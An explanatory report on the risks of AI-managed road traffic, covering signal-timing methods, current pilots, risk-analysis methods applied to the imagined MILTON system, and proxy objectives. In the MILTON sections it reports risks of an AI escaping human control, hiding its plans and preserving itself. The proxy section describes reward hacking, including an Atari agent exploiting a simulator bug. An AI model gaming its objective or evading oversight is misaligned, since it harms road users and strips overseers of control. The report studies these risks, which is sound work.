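# Risks of AI-managed road traffic: how an optimising system can undermine its own goals

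## What an AI traffic manager controls and what it is asked to achieve

An AI traffic manager is software that uses learning or optimisation to set the signals, routes, speed limits, tolls or fleet movements on a road network. Adaptive signal control, which times traffic lights according to measured traffic instead of a fixed plan, has run in large cities for decades. Newer systems work out their own timing rules from experience, using cameras and vehicle data as well as wires buried in the road. The owners of such a system usually want it to deliver safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance. It can damage any of these while doing exactly what its designers specified, because of what it measures and what it can change.

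All these systems follow the same loop. Sensors register vehicles, and software uses the readings to estimate how many are queuing and how many are approaching. The software then makes a decision based on that estimate, such as giving the main road ten more seconds of green. A controller in a roadside cabinet carries it out, or a sign or phone displays a message. Most drivers simply go through the junction, but over days and weeks some notice that the main road has become quicker and switch to it. The sensors then begin to register different traffic from what the software planned for.

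An AI traffic manager's decisions depend on how well its sensors measure traffic. The usual sensor is an inductive loop, a coil in the road surface that detects metal passing above it. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* that many junctions have no loops or badly maintained ones, and that a loop registers a vehicle only as it passes, which leaves much of a queue uncounted. Pedestrians are counted even less accurately, because the common push-button system logs the first press and normally ignores later ones, so it produces the same record for one person waiting as for thirty.

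### Cycle, split and offset

A phase is a set of traffic movements that get a green light together, such as both directions of the main road. The cycle is the time the lights take to run once through all their phases. The split is each phase's share of that time, and the offset is the time between the start of the cycle at one junction and the start of the cycle at the next.

Engineers often calculate the first two with Webster's method. In its simplest form, which assumes steady traffic and no spare capacity, the shortest workable cycle is

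C = N × L / (1 − V × h / 3600)

where N is the number of phases, L the seconds lost each time the lights change, V the hourly traffic in the busiest lane of each phase added together, and h the number of seconds between vehicles as a queue moves off. Take two phases, four lost seconds each, two seconds between vehicles, and busiest lanes carrying 1,000 and 600 vehicles an hour. The cycle comes to 72 seconds. Eight are lost, and the remaining 64 go to the phases in proportion to their traffic, 40 seconds and 24. Now add 100 vehicles an hour, about 6 per cent. The cycle doubles to 144 seconds. With a cycle shorter than the formula gives, queues grow without limit; with a longer one, as Wei and colleagues note, average delay rises in step with the cycle. Junctions near capacity are touchy, and small errors in the estimate of traffic matter a great deal there.

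The offset is simpler. If the second green starts later by the time it takes to drive between the two junctions, a group of cars meets green at both. At 50 km/h, a gap of 250 metres takes 18 seconds. Cars going the other way that leave the second junction as its light turns green reach the first one 36 seconds into its 40-second green, so most of them have to stop. A compromise between the two directions is possible, but even a row of ordinary traffic lights involves some choice about whose journey matters more.

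### SCATS, SCOOT, Surtrac and learned control

SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, runs at more than 63,000 junctions in 33 countries. It selects from a library of plans supplied by engineers. At the end of each cycle, it computes the fraction of each green that traffic used, called the "degree of saturation". If 15 vehicles crossed during a 40-second green at two seconds each, they used 30 seconds, so the degree of saturation was 0.75. It would have been 0.6 under a plan that gave that phase 50 seconds, and 1.0 under one that gave it 30. According to Wei and colleagues, SCATS makes this estimate for every phase of every plan and adopts the plan with the lowest total. Regional computers set cycle lengths, splits and offsets, while the controller at each junction can extend a green, end it early or skip a phase that nobody has requested.

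The British system SCOOT, the Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique, dates from 1979 and adjusts the three quantities more directly. It groups neighbouring junctions into regions, then moves green time between phases to balance their delays, changes the cycle to limit total delay, and shifts the offsets to coordinate the junctions. The gain is usually estimated at about 15 per cent over fixed plans, which are easy to improve on. London is now replacing SCOOT with a newer system, FUSION, with a target of 4,350 sites by the end of the 2030/31 financial year.

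In Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, each junction plans its own signals instead of following a regional plan. It treats approaching groups of vehicles as jobs waiting for a single machine and recomputes their schedule second by second. It then sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic it is about to release, which lets them coordinate without a central computer. Surtrac went live at nine junctions in one Pittsburgh neighbourhood in 2012. Its developers measured the results themselves and reported travel times more than 25 per cent lower and waits about 40 per cent lower.

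Engineers wrote the procedure each of these systems uses to set signal timings from traffic. In reinforcement learning, they write a score instead, and the software learns a procedure by trial and error. The state is a description of the junction at a given moment, such as queue lengths, waiting times and which phase is green. The action is what the controller may do, for instance keep the present phase or move to the next. The reward is a number the controller receives after each action, typically a weighted mix of queue length, waiting time and delay. Training adjusts the controller to collect as much reward as possible over time, so what goes into the reward determines what the controller learns. Later rewards count for less. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, a queue ten steps ahead has about a third of the weight of the same queue now.

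Learning by trial and error involves trying bad timings, which a city cannot easily do with real drivers, so researchers mostly train and test controllers in simulators. The results there are good, but it is much less certain how far they carry over to real roads. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that almost all earlier studies used very simplified signals, with few phases in a fixed order, and its own more realistic test took place on a simulated corridor. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) covers a single simulated junction and leaves out any effect on neighbouring ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) points out that researchers tend to compare their controllers with fixed-time plans, although the prevailing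 practice on real roads is actuated control, in which detectors extend or end a green by simple rules. A learned controller that beats a fixed-time plan may therefore be no better than the signals already in use.

### The other levers

Traffic signals are the most familiar control, but an AI traffic manager can use several others. Ramp metering uses lights on motorway entries to release vehicles at a controlled rate; the SCATS version, in use in Auckland, recalculates that rate every ten seconds. Variable speed limits slow traffic ahead of a jam so that vehicles reach it more gradually. Route guidance suggests routes through apps or roadside signs. Tolls that vary with the time of day or the traffic make some trips more expensive, to encourage people to change or cancel them. Fleet dispatch sends taxis, delivery vans or driverless cars where an operator wants them.

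These controls differ in how much choice they leave the driver. Drivers must stop at a red light, but they can ignore a suggested route, and they can choose whether to pay a toll depending on what they can afford. In a driverless fleet, vehicles carry out the system's commands without a human deciding whether to comply.

### What is on the road in 2025 and 2026

Much of what cities now call AI traffic control is mainly sensing. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* describes how ferries at Manly in Sydney can raise the number of people at one crossing from a dozen to more than a thousand within minutes. Thermal cameras there detect the crowd and the lights adapt to it, which partly makes up for the push-button's inability to register how many people are waiting. The system went live in June 2025. Preliminary results in slides from SCATS show a 34 per cent fall in instances of one or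 more people starting to cross on the flashing red signal. *Smart technology trial to save commuters time and money*, from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, reports that the state is testing software that detects crashes on existing roadside cameras and alerts traffic centre staff, who still make the decisions. A pilot in Petaling Jaya, Malaysia, goes a little further. RCR Wireless' *Malaysia pilots AI traffic intelligence system* (2025) describes a platform meant to optimise light cycles and recommend diversions during roadworks and emergencies.

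Other small-scale projects let software set the timing itself. The council of Moreton Bay in Queensland plans to fit one junction in the suburb of Petrie with four cameras and two lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. City of Moreton Bay's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026) says the new controller will manage each movement separately, without a fixed grouping or sequence of phases. The pilot is due to start later in 2026. According to iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI*, the first site will run for 12 months and the whole pilot should end in early 2029. Information Age overstated the contrast with older lights when it described conventional controllers as working on schedules that ignore changes in traffic. Fixed-time lights work that way, but actuated lights and SCATS adjust to traffic.

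Glasgow's year-long scheme gives buses priority at more than 20 junctions along one road. LBC's *Glasgow to pilot AI-assisted bus priority project in bid to boost efficiency* mentions cuts in journey time of "up to 50%" in an earlier, smaller trial, but this is a best case and the average may be very different. Brisbane intends to connect AI to the lights at 37 of its busiest junctions for six months from early 2027. Inside Local Government's *Australian-first AI traffic lights signal new era for Brisbane drivers* calls it the first Australian use of AI to coordinate several sets of lights. The city expects travel times to fall by up to 15 per cent, but the trial has not begun. Operators will keep control of the lights and set the priorities among cars, buses, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, according to the broadcaster ABC as relayed in ПРАЙМ's *Австралия выделит средства на проект по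 управлению светофорами с помощью ИИ* (2026).

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the latest systems proposed for controlling traffic signals. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reviews designs in which software writes traffic data into a text prompt and the model works out the next signal phase. One model in the review detected and resolved traffic conflicts on simulated data with 83 per cent accuracy, which is respectable for a research prototype but far too low for a system that acts unchecked. In *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026) examined 35 studies of such models in transport. The model made or guided decisions or produced forecasts in 25 of them, but only two of the 35 had even partly implemented any security measure.

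None of these schemes gives software a whole road network to run alone. SCATS and SCOOT cover whole cities, but they control only signals, follow procedures that engineers wrote, and have staffed control rooms. AI managers of whole road networks exist only in forecasts. The most detailed forecast, *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023), describes MILTON, an imagined system that runs the roads of one Australian state around 2050.

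### The four goals

McLean and colleagues also supply definitions of the four stated goals. The table sets each beside a measure that traffic authorities commonly use.

| Goal | Definition in McLean and colleagues, condensed | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fewer accidents, injuries and deaths among all road users; better behaviour, safer vehicles and safer infrastructure | Crashes, injuries and deaths |
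| Efficiency | Less congestion, shorter journeys, better freight movement | Delay: actual travel time minus the time the trip would take at the speed limit |
| Environmental sustainability | Lower emissions, less air pollution, protection of natural resources, greener forms of transport | Carbon dioxide and pollutants, usually estimated from traffic data |
| Economic performance | A cheaper transport system that also generates economic growth | Running costs, plus the money value of lost time |

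The definitions are broad and include things no traffic controller can affect, such as the safety of the cars themselves. The economic goal can also conflict with itself, since growth tends to bring more traffic and traffic costs money.

The measures also differ in how quickly and reliably they can be obtained, which affects everything a learning system does. Delay can be measured within seconds. Crashes at a single junction are so rare that it may take years to tell whether a change in their number is meaningful. Emissions figures mostly come from models. Estimates of economic cost depend heavily on who makes them. Information Age cites one that puts American congestion at $1,480 a head each year and a review that put it at $131. A controller that needs a score every few seconds can use only delay, and research practice reflects that. Wei and colleagues list travel time, queue length, number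 of stops and throughput as the measures of a good signal plan. They write that safety comes from separating conflicting movements in time, and do not discuss it further.

### Safety interlocks

Safety interlocks maintain that separation. They are fixed devices or rules, apart from the AI, that block dangerous commands. The most basic is a conflict table, which records whether each pair of movements may have green at once. The controller rejects any command that breaks it. Many cabinets also contain an independent monitor wired to the lamps, which puts the junction into flashing mode if conflicting greens appear anyway. Other rules require a yellow and a short all-red period between conflicting greens, together some 3 to 6 seconds, so that vehicles can stop or clear the junction, and a minimum green that gives pedestrians time to cross. Even a badly trained AI controller cannot send two streams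 of traffic into each other as long as these rules hold and it cannot change them.

People choose the numbers, though, and can revise them. Moreton Bay's pilot includes a shorter all-red period, which the council says keeps safe margins. The interlock will enforce the new value just as it enforced the old one, whether or not that value is safe.

Another protection is that junctions under area-wide control can generally keep operating on their own when the link to the central computer fails. The 1News opinion article *AI powered traffic lights trialled but who gets priority* (2026) argues for similar protections with AI, so that signals return to fixed timing if the software fails or is attacked, and operators can take over in an emergency. These protections work for failures that a person or system detects, but a controller that runs normally while producing poor plans gives no sign of failure.

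At the junction whose cycle grew to 144 seconds, no greens conflict and every yellow has its proper length. If pedestrians get one walk signal per cycle, lasting the five seconds usual in South Australia, someone who arrives at a random moment waits about 67 seconds on average. Guidance for junction designers rates risky crossing as highly likely once the average wait exceeds 60 seconds. The plan moves more cars without breaking any rule in the cabinet, but it will lead some pedestrians to cross on red.

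## How the risks are surveyed in advance

Engineers have traditionally looked for dangers by checking a design part by part. In failure mode and effects analysis, an analyst lists the components, how each could fail and what would follow. For a set of traffic lights, the list would include a blown lamp, a dead detector and a loose cable. It would miss the 144-second signal plan that leads pedestrians to cross on red, because every component works as it should under that plan. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* uses the term "component interaction accidents" for harm like this, which arises when parts that have not failed interact dangerously.

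To foresee such harm, analysts have to study how the machines, their users and the organisations in charge affect one another. Three methods for this come up repeatedly in road transport research: EAST Broken Links, STPA and Net-HARMS. The MILTON study used EAST Broken Links.

### The imagined system

McLean and colleagues imagine MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network) as an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at human level or above. An Australian state government owns it and has only recently introduced it. Driverless cars share the roads with semi-automated and human-driven cars, which the researchers assumed would still be in use in 2050. MILTON controls the driverless vehicles, electronic signs, roadside equipment and surveillance systems. It communicates with people through apps, radio, social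 media and displays in their cars, and a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

The researchers chose 2050 to fit forecasts that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2070. Those forecasts came from expert surveys published in 2011 and 2016, so they were at least seven years old when the study came out. The study takes the dates as a premise, but much of its analysis would hold without them. For example, a driver who gets no warning of a jam will be late whether an AGI or an ordinary control room should have sent it. The entries about MILTON hiding its plans from its controllers depend much more on the premise.

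The team described this world in three online workshops, using an earlier model of how Australia controls its road system today. Six of the eight authors then met for two days and drew three networks. The other two reviewed the networks, and the six revised them until they agreed.

The task network has five broad tasks, divided into 37 sub-tasks: operating the road system, monitoring it, operating MILTON, managing MILTON, and managing public relations. Humans monitor only the management of MILTON. Two tasks are linked if they happen together, or if one follows the other, depends on it or affects how it is done. The social network has 33 actors, which include people, organisations and devices, such as cyclists, insurers, police, cameras and phone apps. The information network has 41 pieces of information, including traffic status, crash and injury data, road conditions, complaints and MILTON's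 own plans.

A simple measure of how tightly such a network hangs together is its density, the number of links divided by the number there could be. With n items and links that run in one direction,

density = links / (n × (n − 1))

The five tasks have 15 of 20 possible links, a density of 0.75. The 33 actors have 546 of 1,056, or about half, and the 41 pieces of information have 433 of 1,640, or about a quarter. McLean and colleagues take the high density for tasks as a sign that poor work on one would quickly spoil the others. That is plausible, but the density also depends on how broadly they defined the tasks. They kept the tasks broad so that the analysis would stay manageable, and broad tasks are nearly always related to each other.

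More surprisingly, MILTON receives information from only 12 of the other 32 actors, while phone apps receive it from 30 and the police from 28. The authors expect MILTON to have no direct connection to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so it would have to reach them through apps and the media. If so, a government could own the AI that runs its roads and still depend on private app companies to tell pedestrians what the AI is doing.

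### Breaking one link

The three networks are the standard output of EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork). The "broken links" step uses them to survey risks. The analyst takes a link between two tasks or two actors and looks up what information should pass along it. For each piece of information, the analyst supposes that it does not arrive and records the sender, the receiver, the missing information and the consequence.

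In one entry, MILTON is the sender, the drivers of semi-automated cars are the receivers, and the missing information is traffic status, which the drivers need to choose a route. Suppose a crash closes two of three motorway lanes at eight in the morning. MILTON detects it and reroutes the driverless cars, but the semi-automated cars show their drivers normal traffic. Those drivers continue towards the closure and join the queue, which grows faster than MILTON planned for. McLean and colleagues record the outcome more briefly, as inefficient travel and an inefficient road system, and list it under efficiency.

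Changing one element gives a different risk. If the same drivers fail to receive information on road conditions, they may set out on a flooded or icy road, which the paper classes as a safety risk. If connected driverless cars fail to report traffic status to MILTON, it plans routes using inaccurate traffic information, and the error affects everyone who follows its advice.

The entries are short and leave a lot open. The one about semi-automated cars gives no cause for the loss of information, which might be a phone network failure, a bad software update or a dispute with an app company, and does not estimate how many drivers are affected or for how long. The method also considers only whether information arrives, although late or wrong information can do more harm than none. Drivers may turn on the radio for traffic news if their screen is blank, but they have no reason to if it shows the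 traffic of half an hour ago.

One author broke all the links, a second checked the results, and the rest of the team then reviewed them. Another author sorted the risks into categories. A risk could go into more than one category. For instance, if MILTON loses track of the connected vehicles, it can't manage them safely or efficiently, so that risk counts under both safety and efficiency.

### What the 363 risks count

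| Category | Risks from links between tasks | Risks from links between actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risks | 141 | 222 | 363 |
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Environmental sustainability | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Removal from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Design | none listed | 26 | 26 |
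| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The categories add up to more than 363 because some risks are counted in more than one. Half of the risks involve safety. McLean and colleagues write that safety and efficiency together account for more than 80 per cent of the risks, but the published counts are not enough to check this. The two categories have 315 entries in total, which would be 87 per cent of the risks if none belonged to both. The researchers say that such overlaps were common, and each one lowers the share.

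The number of risks the table shows in each category depends on how finely the list of 41 pieces of information divides that category, so the table can't show that an AI traffic manager threatens safety nine times as much as it threatens the environment. The list has separate items for hazards, incidents, road conditions, crash and injury data, vehicle status and road user behaviour, all of which bear on safety, but only one item for environmental data and one for financial data. All six environmental examples printed in the paper concern the environmental data item, and all six economic examples concern the financial data item. Splitting environmental data into carbon dioxide, exhaust pollutants, noise and tyre dust could have produced up to four times as many environmental risks from the same imagined world.

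The counts also ignore how often a link would break and how much harm would follow. Suppose traffic status fails to reach drivers on one day in a hundred, and 20,000 of them lose six minutes each time. Together they lose 2,000 hours on each bad day, or an average of 20 hours a day. If the failure happened on one day in ten thousand, the average loss would be 12 minutes a day for all 20,000 drivers combined. The study would count one risk in either case. A city with money to protect only some of its data links would have to find out those frequencies itself.

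The paper lists as a limitation that its social network includes only interactions between MILTON and another actor. But it reports 546 links among 33 actors, and a network in which every link begins or ends at MILTON could have at most 64. Every example in the paper has MILTON at one end, so the most likely explanation is that the researchers drew the whole network and then broke only MILTON's own links. The paper's figures imply 31 such links, with about seven risks per link. Whatever the explanation, the survey leaves out problems between other actors, such as a navigation app that sends drivers down a street the police have just closed.

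The study's findings about learning depend less on the choice of categories. For almost every risk, the researchers recorded whether the missing information would stop MILTON, the road system or both from improving. Among the risks from links between tasks, they judged that 56 would hold back MILTON, 23 the road system and 62 both. Among those from links between actors, the figures were 12, 163 and 46. These are judgements, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Missing crash data may have no visible effect on the day, unlike a missing traffic report, but without it MILTON will not learn that a new type of crash is becoming common and will go on producing the conditions that cause it. Even if the data arrive, they may lack what MILTON needs, because police often write crash reports for legal purposes and not to prevent the next crash, as McLean and colleagues point out.

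The largest gap arises because the method can register only information that goes missing. The study includes an entry in which MILTON never receives its objectives, and the authors reason that it might then pursue aims of its own and slip out of human control. The study has no entry for an objective that arrives intact but is a bad one. Suppose the designers tell an AI traffic manager to minimise the delay to vehicles. Its cameras count every pedestrian correctly, all its data links work, and it chooses the 144-second cycle because it serves that objective. An analyst who checks the links one at a time will find no fault to report.

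McLean and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not consider cyber-attacks or what might happen if MILTON were connected to the internet, and that nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks. They explain the lack of outside checks by saying that nobody is building an AGI road manager, so no experts on one exist. This defence is rather weak, because much the same team had already shown how outsiders can help with a system that is still to come. In *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system* (Read, McLean and colleagues, 2023), ten outside experts from government, research, consulting and technology firms reviewed a model of how Australia controls new road technology. They had worked in other road transport roles for an average of 18.5 years, and they corrected the model's list of actors and the feedback that passes between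 them. People like these could surely judge whether a state government would act on crash data from MILTON, or whether freight companies would share theirs.

That earlier study also found that the feedback missing from Australia's present arrangements included monitoring of how people change their behaviour in response to new technology. Without it, an authority could lengthen the wait at a crossing, as at the junction with the long cycle, and never learn that more people had begun to cross on red. Paul Salmon, who worked on both studies, returned to AI and transport safety in a five-page article, *These aren't the droids you're looking for* (2025).

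### STPA and Net-HARMS at the same junction

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses on commands rather than information. *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA* (El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) sets out its steps. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, then draws the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The analyst next identifies unsafe control actions, which are commands that could lead to a loss in some situation, and finally writes requirements that would rule them out. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, which deals with autonomous ships, adds that the analysis includes scenarios explaining how each unsafe command could arise.

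At the junction, the loss might be an injury to a pedestrian. The AI traffic manager sends timings to the roadside controller, the controller switches the lamps, and cameras report the queues. One of the manager's commands is "keep the main road green". Analysts normally consider four ways a command can be unsafe. The manager may fail to give the command when it is needed, such as when an ambulance approaches on the main road. It may give the command when that is dangerous. It may give it too early or too late, such as before a slow walker has reached the kerb, although a safety interlock should prevent this. Or it may keep the command in force too long, as with the 144-second cycle, where the main road stays green while people at the kerb lose patience.

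Once the long green is on the list, the analyst looks for explanations. The cameras may have missed the pedestrians, which EAST Broken Links would also have found, or they may have detected them but the designers left pedestrians out of the software's objective. Either way, the analyst can write a requirement, for example that a walk signal must come within 60 seconds of a request. Because STPA starts from what the system does, it can catch a system that has all the information it needs but a bad objective. It still depends on the analyst's judgement, since an analyst who lists only collisions between vehicles as losses has no reason to call the long green unsafe.

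In Net-HARMS, the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System, the analyst starts with a task network like the one in EAST, lists ways in which each task could go wrong, and then follows every risk along the links to see what new risks it creates in other tasks. Its developers call these new risks "emergent risks".

At the junction, such a chain might begin with the task of setting the signals, where the risk is a long wait for people on foot. This affects the task of crossing the road, because some people now cross on red. Drivers with a green light brake for them, so fewer cars get through on each green and the queue on the main road grows. The detectors report the longer queue correctly, and the manager responds by giving the main road still more green, which lengthens the wait at the crossing. The other two methods lead an analyst to this loop less directly. EAST Broken Links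 would find no missing information, and an analyst using STPA would find the loop only by thinking of it while explaining the long green.

Following risks from task to task takes a lot of work. MILTON's 37 sub-tasks form 1,332 ordered pairs and 46,620 ordered chains of three different sub-tasks. Most of these are irrelevant because most sub-tasks have no link to each other, but the analyst has to decide which ones to pursue, and that choice will depend heavily on what the analyst already suspects.

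### Whether analysts find the same risks

A survey of risks is more convincing if a second analyst, or the same analyst a month later, would produce much the same list. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) had participants apply three methods, STPA, EAST Broken Links and Net-HARMS, on two separate occasions. They measured reliability by comparing each person's two sets of results, and validity by comparing the results with a reference analysis. Both were weak to moderate for all three methods. STPA produced the most risks, but they found no statistically significant difference between the methods.

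The test sorts an analyst's answers in the way doctors sort the results of a medical test. A hit is a risk that both the analyst and the reference list contain. A miss is on the reference list only, and a false alarm is on the analyst's list only. A correct rejection is a candidate that both left out. One common summary is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

r = (H × R − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(R + F)(R + M))

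where H stands for hits, R for correct rejections, F for false alarms and M for misses. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and is around 0 for guesswork. Take 100 candidate risks, of which the reference list contains 40. An analyst who finds 20 of the 40 and adds 10 false alarms scores 0.36. To get just above 0.8, the analyst could miss only five and raise four false alarms.

Agreement is no better when the accident has already happened. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports a companion experiment on methods for explaining past accidents. Thirty safety professionals analysed the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. They did so twice, four weeks apart, with three methods, and the work took 180 hours in all. The researchers gave them a list of contributing factors, so they did not have to find these themselves. Agreement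 was again weak to moderate, and the researchers regard about 0.8 as the acceptable level. In a separate health care comparison cited in the paper, three teams using the same method drew 15, 21 and 31 links between causes.

The number of risks in a broken-links survey depends on how many links the team has drawn and how many pieces of information it has attached to them. If three teams can differ by a factor of two over causes in health care, another team could easily have found 200 risks for MILTON, or 600. The individual entries in the MILTON survey may still be good.

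*Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* compared participants' work with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly with Net-HARMS, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the results. The accident study suggests caution, because pooling unreliable lists adds false alarms as well as hits. For an AI traffic manager this may be acceptable at an early stage, since engineers can discard a false alarm later but cannot consider a risk that nobody wrote down. The MILTON team, however, had one author make a list and the other members review it, instead of pooling independent lists. Reviewers are usually better at correcting the risks already listed than at noticing missing ones.

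Some evidence favours STPA. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared it with EAST Broken Links, Net-HARMS and a fourth method on an invented workplace with heavy manual work. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest rate of false alarms and the highest Matthews coefficient. But only one analyst used each method, so STPA may have come first because the best analyst used it. The larger test by Hulme and colleagues does not have this problem and found no significant difference.

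The people who develop the methods already know about these limitations. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, by Salmon and colleagues, says that the field lacks evidence of reliability and validity and has too few methods that can predict behaviour. TRL's *Systems Thinking in Transport Safety*, an introductory guide for the UK Department for Transport, concludes that the analysts' mindset matters far more than which tool they use. This may well be true, but it is little help to a city that has to decide whether a consultant's list of risks is complete.

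### Literature reviews, questionnaires and crash records

Other surveys collect what people already know or believe. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Transportation*, combined a literature review with a questionnaire and interviews for the Wisconsin Department of Transportation. For traffic operations, such as signal timing and ramp metering, their review lists three main difficulties: getting accurate data in real time, placing sensors well, and weighing several objectives against each other in congested areas. For safety applications, it adds false detections, heavy computing needs, privacy, and the balance between safety and traffic flow.

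Several of these are problems with objectives, which EAST Broken Links cannot detect, so the review fills part of that gap. But a review covers only what researchers have chosen to study. If the pedestrians in their simulators always wait for the green signal, the resulting papers will not show that real pedestrians might cross without it.

The questionnaire drew 155 responses from 17 states, but only 34 people finished it and another 13 got more than halfway. Nearly half of the respondents worked in research, and just 6.5 per cent, about five people, worked in operations. Respondents rated the benefits and risks of AI from 1 to 5, and the average benefit for each of six areas fell between 3.9 and 4.3. Chen and colleagues found that people associated safety applications with high benefits and also with higher risks, particularly to public trust and ethics. They also found that state agencies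 cared most about trustworthiness and practical use, while academics put more weight on innovation and technical readiness. Because the sample included so many academics, the averages will lean towards the academic view.

Scores like these measure opinion, and those from five operations staff cannot establish how dangerous an AI signal controller is. The answers are more useful where respondents describe their own situation. Among those who answered the question on training, 48.3 per cent had no formal training in AI, and only 17.2 per cent had any in data ethics and security. These percentages are rough, as the group apparently numbered only 29, but they point to a risk that neither MILTON's networks nor an STPA diagram would show by default. An analyst using either method can place a human supervisor above the AI without establishing whether that person can tell a good signal plan from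 a bad one.

Respondents also rated the quality of different kinds of data. Traffic and map data scored well, while text scored worst, especially social media posts and written accounts of incidents, which are full of abbreviations, misspellings and ambiguity. This is worrying in light of the MILTON study, because an AI traffic manager would have plenty of clean data on delay and much poorer data on why people get hurt.

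Crash records describe events that really happened, but they offer little help with a system that does not exist yet, and they build up slowly even for one that does. They may also omit the relevant facts. To connect an injury with the 144-second cycle, an investigator would need to know how long the pedestrian had been waiting, and police have little reason to record that on a form meant to establish who broke the law. El Badaoui and colleagues criticise methods based on past collisions because they treat risk as fixed, when roads, vehicles and behaviour all change. They cite an application of STPA to road safety inspections in Austria, which found that the inspections reacted to problems instead of anticipating them, paid too little attention to how people, vehicles and roads interact, and lacked feedback on whether anyone had carried out the recommendations.

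They also criticise STPA, which in its usual form examines a design but doesn't identify what to watch once the system is running. They propose that the operators of a road system write down what each party assumes about the others and keep checking those assumptions. For every command or report that someone relies on, they ask whether it is available, on time and accurate, who has authority over it, and under what conditions it holds. Checking timing and accuracy would catch the half-hour-old traffic report that a survey of broken links misses. Each assumption then gets an indicator, a threshold and an action to take when the indicator crosses the threshold.

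For the junction, the assumption would be that people wait for the walk signal. The indicator could be the share who start to cross on red, which cameras like those at Manly can measure. If that share rose above a level chosen in advance, the operators would shorten the cycle and accept a longer queue of cars. El Badaoui and colleagues have shown that they can draw up such a scheme for the UK road network, but not that it reduces deaths. A city has thousands of junctions, so the scheme could also become unmanageable. When other researchers used a related method at a drinking-water treatment works, it generated so many warning signs that keeping track of them was itself a problem.

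## Measured objectives that differ from the real goal

An AI traffic manager can have all the information it needs and still work towards the wrong target, as with the 144-second cycle. A learning system needs frequent scores, so designers have it optimise a proxy objective, a quantity that normally moves with the goal, such as the number of cars queuing. Most proxies are sensible, and shorter queues usually do mean shorter journeys. But a system that searches hard enough may find a way to improve the proxy while moving further from the goal, which researchers call reward hacking.

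### What counts as a bad proxy

A bad proxy can make drivers on one approach to a junction wait far too long even when the detectors work, the code runs as intended and nobody decided that these drivers should wait. The wait follows from the number the controller optimises, so maintenance will not remove it. Other causes of the same wait have different remedies. A technician can repair a failed detector that registers an empty road, and a programmer can correct a bug that makes the program read the wrong lane's data. The council may also have decided to put buses on the main road first and accepted the longer wait, a trade-off that residents can argue about.

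Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found a bug of this sort while studying bad proxies in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained programs to play an Atari game and rewarded them for keeping their plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some programs exploited a simulator error that held the plane still at the start of a level while the clock ran on. Fixing the simulator would have stopped this without any change to the reward, which was fine because programs that flew better survived longer and also scored more points.

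The same paper sorts bad proxies into three kinds. In a misweighted proxy, designers include the right things in the wrong proportions, for example by penalising hard acceleration too lightly for the fuel it wastes. In an ontological error, they measure the wrong thing for the concept they have in mind, such as average speed instead of the time people take to get home, or toll revenue instead of economic benefit. In an error of scope, they measure the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

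Scope errors can look like sensor faults. Suppose a camera covers only the last 50 metres before the stop line, enough for about eight cars. A queue of 30 cars, or any longer queue, then counts as eight. The camera is working to specification, so it would pass a maintenance check.

### Why travel time is rarely the reward

Designers seldom reward a traffic-light controller directly for short travel times, though that is the obvious choice. Wei and colleagues give several reasons. A vehicle's travel time depends on things other than the lights, including how fast it would go on an empty road. The controller usually has no information about where a vehicle is heading. And nobody can measure travel time until the journey ends, by which point the controllers at several junctions have each made many decisions, so it is hard to tell which decisions shortened or lengthened it.

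Designers use quantities they can measure right after each decision. Besides queue length and waiting time, these include the change in total delay since the last decision, average speed, the number of stops, and throughput (the number of vehicles that get through). Designers usually combine such measures by giving each a weight. Wei and colleagues object that nothing guarantees this combination will minimise travel times, and that small changes in the weights can produce very different results. They know of no principled way to choose the weights.

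Queue length on its own has better support. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, prove that at a simplified junction, minimising the average queue also minimises the average travel time. Each second, every waiting car adds one second of waiting, so the total wait equals the average queue multiplied by the length of the period. Dividing by the number of cars gives

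average travel time = (period × average queue) / number of cars + driving time

If 900 cars pass in an hour and an average of 15 are waiting, the average wait is 3,600 × 15 / 900 = 60 seconds. If the average queue falls to 10, the wait falls to 40 seconds. The proof gives queues in the distant future the same weight as those in the next second, whereas learned controllers generally give later queues less weight.

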